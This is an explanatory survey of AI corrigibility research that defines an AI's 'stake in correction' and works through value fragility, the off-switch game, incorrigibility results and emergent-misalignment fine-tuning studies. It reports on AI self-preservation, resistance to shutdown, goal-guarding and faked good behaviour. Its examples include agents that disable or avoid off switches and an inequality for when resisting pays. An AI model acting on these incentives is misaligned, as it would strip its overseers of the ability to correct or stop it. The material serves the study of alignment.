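# Measuring how far an AI's learned values are from the intended ones

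## Why "almost the right values" needs a measure

Training does not reliably give an AI system exactly the values its developers intended. If the system's values are slightly off, its developers may want to correct it by retraining it, changing its goals or switching it off. Alignment researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it accepts such corrections instead of resisting them. How hard an AI with slightly wrong values would resist depends partly on how much it stands to lose, which in turn depends on how far its values are from the intended ones. That distance needs a definition, and researchers have proposed several. Two sets of values can be close under one definition and far apart under another.

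### From a small error to a small stake

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) argues that almost any goal gives an agent an incentive to resist having that goal changed, because the goal is less likely to be achieved once the agent stops pursuing it. On this view, changing an agent's goal amounts to shutting it down and replacing it with a different agent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) similarly argues that staying on is useful for a wide range of goals, which gives an agent a reason to resist being switched off. The paper quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead".

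These arguments give the incentive a direction but no size. If the replacement agent pursues nearly the same goal, the original goal might still come about nearly as well. That thought leads to a more hopeful argument:

1. Training gives the AI values that differ slightly from the intended ones.
2. Because the error is slight, the AI would rate a future run on the intended values nearly as highly as a future run on its own.
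3. Resisting correction is costly and may fail, so an AI with so little to gain has little reason to try.

The third step depends on going rogue having real downsides for the AI. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks an AI's incentives into four parts: how satisfied it would be with the best option short of going rogue, how averse it is to what going rogue would involve, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power a successful attempt would bring. Nearly right values make the AI more satisfied with the best non-rogue option and leave it less to gain from power. But if it had no aversion to going rogue and no chance of failing, a gain of one per cent would be reason enough to do it.

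The second step is harder to repair because it goes from a "slight" difference between two sets of values to the claim that one of those sets rates one future "nearly as highly" as another. This inference requires a way to measure the difference between the values, and a guarantee that when that difference is small, the difference between the two ratings is also small.

Calling a change in an AI's goals "slight" doesn't establish how much the AI would lose by the standard of its original goals. *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, part of Carlsmith's 2023 report on AIs that fake good behaviour during training, gives the example of an AI that wants paperclips and expects training to make it want blue paperclips instead. Blue paperclips are still paperclips, so the AI would much rather empower this successor than most other agents, and it loses only what the successor spends on paint. Carlsmith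 was asking whether an AI would still have reason to fake good behaviour if its goals were going to shift anyway, and the answer depended on the size of the shift. An AI that tolerated such a shift would also be easier to correct. The two goals differ by only one adjective, but the AI's loss depends on the price of paint. If paint costs next to nothing, the AI gives up almost nothing. If painting a clip costs nine times as much as making one, it gives up nine tenths of its paperclips.

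### A claim about fragility and a question about distance

The worry that small errors in values matter a great deal goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. In the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it are inherited in detail from human morals. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay a single optimised experience forever. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery, but did not care whether it had discovered anything, would spend its existence in an illusion. Yudkowsky wrote, "A single blow and all value shatters", but allowed that not every blow would have this effect.

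Each of these examples deletes one whole component of human value and keeps the rest. The AI therefore has almost the right values if we count components, even though the future it produces is about as wrong as it could be. The essay shows that counting components is a poor way to predict outcomes, but not whether other measures of closeness would do better.

In 2019 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, asked how complex and fragile value is, and doubted that even a slight difference between a description of the good and the good itself would lose everything. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares values to faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators trained on many faces almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. Grace argued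 that Yudkowsky's examples show that value is lost when one of its components is removed entirely, but imply little about the smaller errors one would expect from learning.

Grace called the distance between trained and intended values *d*, and argued that *d* need not be zero. People's values differ even after reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went, so "human values" cover a region rather than a point. Grace conceded that nobody knows how close is close enough. Training on a finite set of examples increases *d* somewhat. Training might also produce an AI that only pretends to have the intended values, in which case *d* could be anything.

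The comparison with faces has a weakness. A generated face is a typical sample from what the model has learned, whereas an AI that optimises searches for the highest-scoring outcome possible, and a learned scoring rule may be least reliable for that outcome.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, responded that Grace's 2019 question took a measure of distance for granted. Two things that are close together among human concepts may be far apart in the representation a neural network has learned. Wentworth therefore restated the fragility argument, which does not need to claim that any distance loses everything. It claims that nobody knows which distance is relevant or how to formalise it, and that value is fragile under many mathematically simple distances. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that machine learning seems good at learning distances, since simple hand-written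 rules for vision would also be fragile, yet trained systems work. Wentworth answered that a network can predict images very well even if its measure of similarity differs from people's, and that nobody could check whether a network had learned the right distance without knowing what that distance was. Alex Turner raised a different objection, that the answer also depends on what the AI can do with its values.

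Stuart Armstrong's post *On the fragility of values* (2011) describes a case where almost the right values still lead to a good outcome. Let U be the right values, written as a function that scores outcomes, and let W be any unwanted addition that always scores between 0 and 1. An AI that maximises U + W falls at most one unit of U short of the best outcome, because W can't make up for a larger loss. If one unit is small on the scale of U, the resulting world is good. Armstrong concluded that values are fairly robust once someone has fully specified them, but fragile while someone is still trying to define them.

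A related argument also uses the phrase "close enough", but it assumes that the AI accepts correction because it wants what its overseer wants, however much it might lose. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, held that an AI with only approximate knowledge of its overseer's preferences would still know that the overseer wants the approximation to improve, and would help improve it. Many nearby starting points would then lead to the same place, forming a "basin of attraction". Wei Dai, in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), asked whether human values have such a basin. One commenter guessed that the basin is very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. If so, the direction of the error matters most, and a single number for distance doesn't show it.

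In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen objects that developers can measure an AI's values only under limited conditions. Gillen compares them to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that their ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They will fix every fault that shows up on the lake but learn little about the faults that don't. Similarly, an AI may match the intended values in every test its developers can run, then depart from them once it has more control, more knowledge and more time to think about its own aims. Any measure of closeness therefore has to specify the situations it covers.

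*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence into a mathematical model. In the model, researchers cannot make the AI's value function equal to the human one. They can only make sure that it passes some test of similarity before releasing the AI to optimise the world. Whether the release is safe depends on the test, and the paper works through three: how often the two functions disagree, how often they disagree by more than a set tolerance, and whether they respond to the same attributes of the world. Safety here means the outcome for humans, and the paper does not calculate what the AI would lose by being corrected.

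### States, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, has terms that make "nearly as good" exact. For example, suppose an app decides each morning how its owner will travel to work. The *state* is the situation the app faces, here a dry or wet day. The *action* is its choice, bicycle or bus. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "cycle when it is dry, take the bus when it is wet". A *reward function* gives a number to each step, which consists of a state, an action and the next state, though in this example the next day's weather doesn't affect the number. The intended values, R_H, are the owner's, and the learned values, R_A, are the app's. The table shows two versions of R_A.

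| Day and journey | Intended values (R_H) | Learned values, version 1 | Learned values, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, bicycle | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dry, bus | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wet, bicycle | 2 | 7 | 100 |
| Wet, bus | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose that half of all days are wet, at random. Agents in reinforcement learning usually count later rewards for less. With a *discount* γ of 0.9, tomorrow's reward counts for 0.9 of its face value, the next day's for 0.81, and so on. The *return* of a policy is the total discounted reward that it collects on average:

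J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

where s and a stand for the state and action on each day and E for the average over the weather. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so the return here is ten times the average daily reward.

By the owner's numbers, cycling on dry days and taking the bus on wet ones averages 8 a day, a return of 80. This is the *optimal policy*, π_H, because no policy does better. Cycling every day returns 60, so its *regret*, the return lost by following it instead of the optimal policy, is 20. The worst policy, cycling only in the rain, returns 40. The *range* from best to worst is therefore also 40, and the regret is half the range. Dividing regret by the range puts losses on a common scale, which is necessary because the units of a reward function are arbitrary.

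Both versions of the app have one wrong entry out of four. In each, the policy with the highest return by the app's own numbers, π_A, is to cycle every day, so the two versions behave identically and the owner loses half of the range either way. But if the owner corrects the app and makes it follow π_H, its return by its own numbers falls from 85 to 80 in version 1, a fifth of the range of 25, and from 550 to 80 in version 2, 96% of the range of 490. Neither a count of wrong entries nor a record of the app's behaviour would reveal this difference.

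A good distance between reward functions should also ignore differences that don't affect how policies rank. If the owner doubled every number in the table, or added three to each, the policies would stay in the same order from best to worst. A *metric*, in the mathematical sense, is zero only between a thing and itself. A *pseudometric* satisfies the other rules of a metric (the distance is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point never shortens it) but can be zero between two different things, such as the owner's table and the doubled one.

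### What the model leaves out

All of this assumes that a reward function, R_A, can describe what the trained AI values. R_A is distinct from the reward signal that developers supply during training. The trained system may not fit any reward function well.

A reward function may not be able to express everything people want. According to Cross and colleagues, David Silver and co-authors argued in 2021 that maximising a reward fully captures human preferences, but later work by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, and by Silviu Pitis, disputes this under specific formalisations. For instance, a reward function that scores single steps can express a wish never to take the same route two days running only if the state includes yesterday's route. R_H is also hard to infer. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that an irrational agent's behaviour does not by itself reveal its preferences,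 and this applies to humans because they are irrational agents.

Grace questions whether real systems maximise. No physical system can compute the best action in every situation, so every real agent is at best a "pseudo-agent", somewhere on a spectrum that starts with the thermostat. A system built from a huge number of if-then reflexes could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to get houses tidied. It could push towards an outcome in most circumstances and still pass up an excellent opportunity to secure it. How much such a system would lose by being corrected predicts little about whether it will resist.

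An AI's motives can also concern actions instead of outcomes. Carlsmith grants that an AI optimising extremely hard for long-term goals that are not exactly right would lead to a roughly valueless world, but denies that a safe AI needs exactly right goals. Carlsmith thinks the motives that matter most for safety are those that make an AI reject rogue options because they are rogue. An AI with such motives might accept a correction even if it meant losing nearly everything it wants from the future. Conversely, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes how an agent could come to treat its own survival as an end in itself. Such an agent might share every other value with its designers and still lose heavily by being switched off. The model can represent this desire for survival, as an error in R_A, more easily than it can represent a motive to reject rogue options.

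The argument from small error needs the assumption in any case, since an AI cannot rate one future "nearly as highly" as another without some way of rating them. Given R_A and R_H, one can measure the gap in the parameters (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), in behaviour (the share of situations in which two policies or two value functions give different answers), or in the reward functions themselves. EPIC and STARC are pseudometrics that compare reward functions after removing differences that leave the preferred policies unchanged. When errors are spread over many situations, one must also choose between the average and the largest error, and to take an average one must decide which situations to include and how heavily to weight them. The test for each measure is whether a small value guarantees a small *stake in correction*, J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_H), which is the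 return that the AI loses by its own values when π_H replaces π_A.

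## What an AI loses by being corrected

The stake in correction compares two futures by the AI's own values. In one, the AI follows π_A, its own best policy. In the other, developers have corrected it and it follows π_H:

stake in correction = J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_H)

Humans also lose something if nobody corrects the AI. The *human loss* compares the same two futures by the intended values:

human loss = J_H(π_H) − J_H(π_A)

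The AI's stake is its regret, measured by its own values R_A, when the future follows the humans' best policy π_H. The human loss is the humans' regret, measured by the intended values R_H, when the future follows the AI's best policy π_A. Neither can be negative, because no policy does better than π_A under R_A or better than π_H under R_H. Dividing each regret by its own range gives a share between 0 and 1. In the commuting example, the human loss was the same with both versions of the app, but the app's stake was far larger in version 2. A distance between R_A and R_H is the same in both directions, so no distance can equal both regrets when they differ.

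The stake uses R_A to score both futures, even though a corrected AI would no longer hold R_A and would be content with π_H. That contentment doesn't count because the AI must decide whether to resist while it still has its old values. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves the related result that an agent able to rewrite itself will not choose to change its utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) if it judges every possible change by its present function.

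### A railway junction

Cross and colleagues give an example in which the AI would lose little and humans would lose everything. Two trains approach a junction, and an AI sets a switch for each train that sends it straight on or makes it turn. Humans want both trains to go straight. Turning slows a train down, and if both turn, they crash. The AI has learned the right value for three of the four outcomes and a badly wrong value for the crash.

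| Outcome | Intended values (R_H) | Learned values (R_A) |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI chooses once, so the return of a policy is simply the value of the outcome it brings about. π_H sends both trains straight on and π_A makes them crash, which gives:

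- stake in correction: 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, out of a range of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, or about a sixth
- human loss: 0.9 − 0.0 = 0.9, out of a range of 0.9 − 0.0 = 0.9, or all of it

The AI rates the crash only slightly above the outcome that humans want, so it has a weak incentive to resist correction. For humans, correction replaces the worst outcome with the best. Cross and colleagues prove that proxies this bad exist in several settings, though not that training is likely to produce them.

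The AI's stake could be even smaller. If it rated the crash at 0.91, it would still cause the crash and humans would still lose everything, but its stake would be 0.01 out of 0.51, or 2%. The opposite can also happen. Suppose turning both trains is safe and slightly faster, so humans rate it at 1.0, but the AI has wrongly learned that it causes a crash and rates it at 0. The AI then sends both trains straight, and humans lose a sixth of their range. But correcting the AI would take away its entire range, so it would have a strong incentive to resist a correction that matters little to anyone else.

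Some algebra shows how one error can lead to such different results. If both sets of values use the same scale, as they do here, adding the two losses and rearranging the terms gives:

stake + human loss = [J_A(π_A) − J_H(π_A)] + [J_H(π_H) − J_A(π_H)]

The right-hand side is how much the AI overrates its own best policy plus how much it underrates the humans' best policy. At the junction, the AI overrates the crash by 1.0 and rates sending both trains straight correctly, so the two losses add up to 1.0. The split between them depends on how much the AI prefers its favourite outcome to the humans' favourite. Raising its rating of the crash from 0.91 to 1.0 adds 0.09 to the stake and nothing to the human loss. Errors about other outcomes have no effect unless they change which policy is best.

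### Correction and shutdown

The formula for the stake only covers corrections that work. After such a correction, an agent at least as capable as the AI optimises the future for the intended values. If "correction" means switching the AI off, J_A(π_H) no longer belongs in the formula. The value of being off replaces it:

stake in shutdown = J_A(π_A) − J_A(off)

Here J_A(off) is the AI's rating of whatever happens once it has stopped running. Suppose that without the AI, the switches at the junction fall back to a position that makes train 1 turn. An AI with exactly the intended values would then lose 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 out of 0.9 by shutting down, or 56% of its range. That is more than three times the share that the crash-seeking AI would lose by accepting correction. If a human signaller took over instead and sent both trains straight, the AI with the intended values would lose nothing. How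 much an AI loses by shutting down therefore depends on what would replace it, and the loss can be large even when its values are exactly the intended ones.

*Corrigibility Transformation* has a similar example. An agent has to reach a target tile on a grid, and its path crosses a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. The agent's goal is the one its designers want, but it still does best by walking straight to the target and refusing to shut down. If the designers forbid refusals, it detours to press the button first. If they reward it for shutting down, it sets out to trigger requests.

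The same paper includes the agent's goal in the state, so its definition of the stake covers both kinds of correction. Let s_G be a state in which the agent has goal G, and s_G′ the same surroundings with the goal changed to G′. The value of each state is judged by G, given that an agent with goal G′ will act on G′. The stake is the difference between the two values, which is what the agent loses if the change happens at that moment. An agent that has already finished most of its work might have little left to lose.

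The paper calls a goal *basic* if its rewards do not depend on which goal the agent has. An agent with a basic goal cares about a correction only because of what its successor would do. If a goal also includes staying the same, the agent has another reason to care, even when its successor would do exactly what it would have done. Carlsmith (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Scheming AIs*. An AI can want a future agent to have power without thinking of that agent as "itself", as long as both pursue the same results. But if the AI's goal refers to its own survival, what it counts as itself also matters.

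An imperfect AI might also gain from correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* allows for this, since an agent may want an update that changes its abilities along with its goal. Measured by its own values, version 1 of the commuting app could earn 85 with its own best policy and 80 with its owner's. If it planned so badly that it earned only 70, a correction that also fixed its planning would raise its score to 80, a gain of 10. The formula leaves out such gains because it compares two policies that are each the best possible for some set of values.

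Cross and colleagues also model weaker optimisation. If all outcomes start out equally likely, one of their optimisers gives each outcome a probability proportional to e^(k × value), where k measures optimising power. At the junction, k = 1 gives a stake of 0.05 and a human loss of 0.12. With k = 10, the figures are 0.09 and 0.61, and as k increases further they approach 0.1 and 0.9. In this example, a moderately powerful AI already has close to the maximum incentive to resist, while the harm it would do to humans keeps growing as it becomes more powerful.

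### From the stake to a choice

An AI with something to lose will not necessarily resist. Let p be the probability that resistance succeeds, and let C be what it costs the AI, in the same units as J_A. If the AI accepts correction, it expects J_A(π_H). If it resists, it expects p × J_A(π_A) + (1 − p) × J_A(π_H) − C. Resisting is therefore the better choice, by the AI's values, when:

p × [J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_H)] > C

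The AI resists if its chance of success times its stake exceeds what it gives up by resisting. At the junction, where the stake is 0.1, an AI with a 50% chance of success would resist only if it gave up less than 0.05 by doing so.

This inequality uses the stake without dividing it by the range. Dividing by the range helps in comparing one set of values with another, but it can mislead about choices. Suppose the junction had a fifth setting that the AI rated at −9 and would never choose. The AI's range would rise from 0.6 to 10, and its stake would fall from a sixth of the range to one per cent, but its reasons for preferring the crash to a clear run would be exactly as strong as before. A stake that is a small share of the range is reassuring only if the AI would lose a larger share by resisting.

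Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* explains when a small stake would be enough. The essay is mainly about AIs that try to take over the world, but Carlsmith applies the same framework to AIs that interfere with shutdown or changes to their goals. He argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. In that case p is close to 1 and C is close to 0, so almost any positive stake is enough, even one per cent of what the AI could get.

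Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip takes over the world to count it again and make spares. The extra certainty is worth almost nothing, so the AI would do this only if it gave up almost nothing by taking over. Carlsmith contrasts this AI with a person who wants to make one paperclip and also to spend the next week with their family. If taking over the world meant a month away from home, this person would stay home and accept being slightly less sure about the paperclip.

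Developers can therefore work on either side of the inequality. In a later essay, Carlsmith separates *motivation control*, which shapes what an AI wants, from *option control*, which shapes what it can do. Motivation control includes bringing R_A closer to R_H, which may reduce the stake, while option control includes making resistance less likely to succeed. Carlsmith thinks the debate has concentrated too much on extreme versions of each, such as an AI that people could trust with any amount of power. Societies usually prevent crime by combining the two, making theft difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

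### How close a successor has to be

An AI with nearly right values might not get 99% of what it wants from a human-run future. The fragility of value is usually discussed as a risk to humans, but it would affect the AI too. If slightly different values generally lead to very different futures, a future optimised for human values would be worth little to the AI. By accepting correction, the AI would then give up nearly everything it could gain from a future optimised for its own values, so it might resist even with a poor chance of success.

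Fragility need not apply equally in both directions, as the junction shows, and it also depends on the shape of the goal. If an AI wants at least one paperclip, it loses nothing when the future goes to an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. If the future goes to the AI that wants at least one, the paperclip maximiser loses almost everything. Carlsmith makes a similar contrast between AIs choosing between a dozen paperclips now and a small chance of a takeover that would yield 10⁷⁰. An AI that values every extra paperclip equally might take the chance, whereas an AI that only wants one would take the dozen.

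Carlsmith's report also asks how similar a successor's goals must be for an AI to be content with it. Carlsmith describes two ways in which an AI that fakes good behaviour during training might still want its altered successor to have power:

- **The differences don't matter to the AI.** It might think that its true values are the ones it would reach after ideal reflection, and that small changes in its goals would not affect where reflection leads. Or it might be like a person who doesn't mind that books and friendships gradually change what they care about.
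- **The differences matter, but only as a discount.** The paperclip maximiser whose successor wants blue paperclips is in this position.

Carlsmith points out that if strong optimisation greatly magnifies small differences between goals, and an AI expects its successor to optimise strongly, the AI can hardly treat those differences as unimportant or expect to lose only a little by being corrected. How much it loses depends on what the successor does with the power it gets.

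Two of Carlsmith's thought experiments illustrate this. In one, a trillionaire offers an altruist billions of dollars to stack bricks in the desert for a million years, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. If the altruist ends up obsessed with bricks and no longer interested in helping anyone, the money won't serve the purpose for which they took the deal. In the other, an animal rights activist works on a factory farm for decades to earn money for animal charities, while a similar machine adjusts the activist's brain. The activist may become hardened to the suffering nearby, and even enjoy parts of the job, but still donate the money at the end. Carlsmith can imagine changes this limited, but suspects that strong training pressure would keep changing goals until they reached whatever form earns the most reward.

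The activist's feelings have changed a great deal, but the outcome is still fairly good by the activist's original values because the money still goes to animals. Counting changed attitudes would overstate the loss here, whereas counting missing components understated it in Yudkowsky's examples.

Carlsmith also considers an argument that AIs would tolerate small changes by default. Training constantly alters an AI's goals, so an AI that fought every alteration would achieve very little. Carlsmith finds this argument fairly plausible for goals that an AI can achieve within a single training episode. It is less clear whether the argument holds for longer-term goals, because training never directly rewards an AI for what happens after the episode ends.

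An AI's tolerance for correction also depends on its alternatives. An altruist trapped in the desert might expect the bricks to change their values badly but keep stacking anyway, because an escape attempt would fail and the machine would then change them even more. In terms of the inequality, this altruist has a large stake but almost no chance of success.

### An agent designed to defer

All of these agents know what they value. Another approach is to build an agent that wants whatever a human wants but is unsure what that is. It might lose nothing by letting the human switch it off, since it would learn something about its own goal from the human's decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a simple game between a robot and a human.

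The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational human allows the action only when U is at least 0.

For example, suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human will block the action whenever it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

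The result depends on the robot being uncertain and on the human choosing well. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice one time in ten. With the beliefs above, waiting is worth 5 and the robot still defers. But if the robot is 95% sure that U is 10, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting only 8.5, so it bypasses the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes the right behaviour, for example in a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also notes that the robot becomes less deferential if it is overconfident or the human is irrational.

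An agent with the right aim may still resist shutdown if it knows something the human doesn't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites this finding from Garber and colleagues, who extended the off-switch game to players with private information.

The proof also requires the robot to have a correct model of what the human might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when that model is wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader framework behind the off-switch game, an AI tries to maximise a human's reward while learning what that reward is. Carey's agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends actions, from which the agent can learn about θ.

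In one case out of ten, the agent's reward function contains a sign error, so it rates the risky action at 2 + 52θ. That is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the faulty agent takes the risk whatever the human recommends. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases. The human loses 50 in each of those, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The human gains at most 2 in any other case, so they lose on average, whatever strategy they use.

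Carey then added a chance to shut the agent down, for a payoff of 0, after it has chosen the risky action but before the harm occurs. This made no difference, because uncertainty helps only if the truth is among the possibilities that the agent considers. The faulty agent calculates that shutting down would lower the payoff by between 2 and 54. It is still uncertain about θ, but neither value of θ would give a sensible human a reason to shut it down. It also assumes that humans occasionally choose at random, so it can dismiss the order as a mistake.

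The sign error is a tiny coding mistake, and the faulty reward function matches the correct one whenever θ = 0. When θ = 1, it overrates the risky action by 104. Carey's game does not show how often such errors would occur, but an off switch is meant for cases in which other safeguards have failed. Carey argued that a wrong prior (the agent's starting beliefs) or a wrong discount rate could cause similar problems.

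Hard-coding the agent to obey shutdown orders works better. The human first recommends the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. A sound agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9. But a faulty agent will avoid the off switch if there is a route around it. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound agent shut down, so the human gets nothing useful from it.

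Carey also tried giving the agent, when it shuts down, exactly the reward it expected from continuing. This is a simple version of *utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. Because the agent expects the same reward either way, it allows the shutdown if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the switch if doing so brings a small benefit, perhaps because it can use the switch's hardware for something else.

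Later proposals do not rely on uncertainty about human values in the same way. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a small set of utilities that guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game with private information. Its formal test of whether the switch works requires that an agent that waits and receives an off command ends up off. *Corrigibility Transformation* first lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, so that it gains nothing by taking other steps to block them. It then scores each action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent may still have a lot at stake under its original goal, but that no longer affects whether it accepts. The method requires that disabling the update channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off, since otherwise the agent has no reason to leave the channel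 alone.

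## Distance between parameters

"Parameter distance" can mean the distance between the parameters of two neural networks, usually called their weights, or between the coefficients of two explicit reward functions, such as the numbers in the commuting app's table. In both cases, it is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding parameters. This is called the straight-line or L2 distance and is written ‖θ − θ′‖. A small distance between coefficients can guarantee a small stake in correction under certain conditions, but nobody has shown that a small distance between network weights does.

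### Different weights, same network

Consider a tiny network that turns an input x into an output:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x) + a₂σ(w₂x)

Each term is a *hidden unit*. It multiplies the input by a weight w, applies the function σ, and multiplies the result by a second weight a. Here σ is ReLU, a common choice that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose the first unit has w = 1 and a = 5, and the second has w = −1 and a = 3. Swapping the two units doesn't change f, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. But it changes all four weights, and the distance between the old list and the new one is 4, when the distance from the old list to zero is only 6. A layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 orderings, which all compute the same function.

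Rescaling can move the weights even further. If we multiply the first unit's w by 1,000 and divide its a by 1,000, the changes cancel and f stays the same, but the weights move by about 999. Larger factors move them further, without limit. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many such transformations, including some that apply to transformers, the networks behind today's language models. In a standard attention layer, for example, we can apply any invertible matrix to the weights that produce "queries" and undo it in the weights that produce "keys".

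Matching up the units of two networks before comparing them removes part of the problem. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) notes that networks trained on the same data from different starting points end up far apart in weights but compute similar functions, and that their weights may be close once the units are reordered. Researchers do not know in general when reordering and rescaling are the only transformations that leave a network's function unchanged.

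Reordering matters less when developers correct an AI by retraining it, because retraining starts from the AI's own weights and the units stay in the same order. But rescaling also causes the opposite problem, in which a small change in weights has a large effect. Setting the first unit's weights to w = 0.001 and a = 5,000 again leaves f unchanged, but adding 0.001 to w now doubles the unit's output. In the original network, the same change would have raised the output by 0.1%.

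Individual weights in real language models also differ greatly in importance. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that a few individual weights are critical to the open OLMo models, while zeroing the largest weights in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it does no harm. A weight's size therefore doesn't show how much the model depends on it.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that a modest change to a network can have broad effects comes from *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the examples never mentioned. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment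 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was labelled as material for a security course.

Many of the follow-up experiments change the weights by a *low-rank* update, using a method called LoRA. For each large matrix of weights W, LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

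W′ = W + AB

The *rank* is the number of columns in A. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, but a rank-1 update needs only 8,000. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rank-1 update of the whole of Meta's Llama3-8B trains about 3 million numbers, or 0.04% of the total. It also reports that training only 13 numbers, with a variant of LoRA, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all of the model's weights raised it to 55.2%.

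Low-rank updates are enough to cause emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on the insecure code. They asked each resulting model the eight questions and had another language model count the answers that were coherent but clearly misaligned. The rate fell as the rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. It was about 0.1% when they trained all the weights.

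Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little room to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training uses a general tendency to misbehave that the model already has. Each step in this series was a single training run, and the pattern did not appear in smaller Qwen2.5 models, where the rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. The rate also depended heavily on the training data. Training on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers 25% to 29% of the time with a rank-32 update and 21% to 22% with full training, while good medical advice produced at most 1%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

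A low-rank update can be described with few numbers, but it can change every entry of W by any amount, so rank doesn't measure distance. Drake and Eberstadt tested distance separately by adding a penalty to full training on insecure code for moving the weights far from their starting values. As the penalty rose, the model stopped learning to write insecure code, but the rate of broad misbehaviour stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%. This rules out the idea that full training had avoided broad misbehaviour only because it moved the weights so far. It doesn't show whether a similar penalty would prevent misbehaviour where it does occur, as with the medical advice.

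The direction of a change seems to matter more than its length. Nadaf found a small set of directions in the *activations* of Qwen2.5-14B, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes text, that were present before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding a vector along them to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

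Distances between activations can also be informative where distances between weights are not. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used the original model's activations to measure how close each test question was to the harmful training data. The closer the question, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This distance predicts where misbehaviour will appear once someone has chosen the harmful data, but it does not measure how far the model's values have moved.

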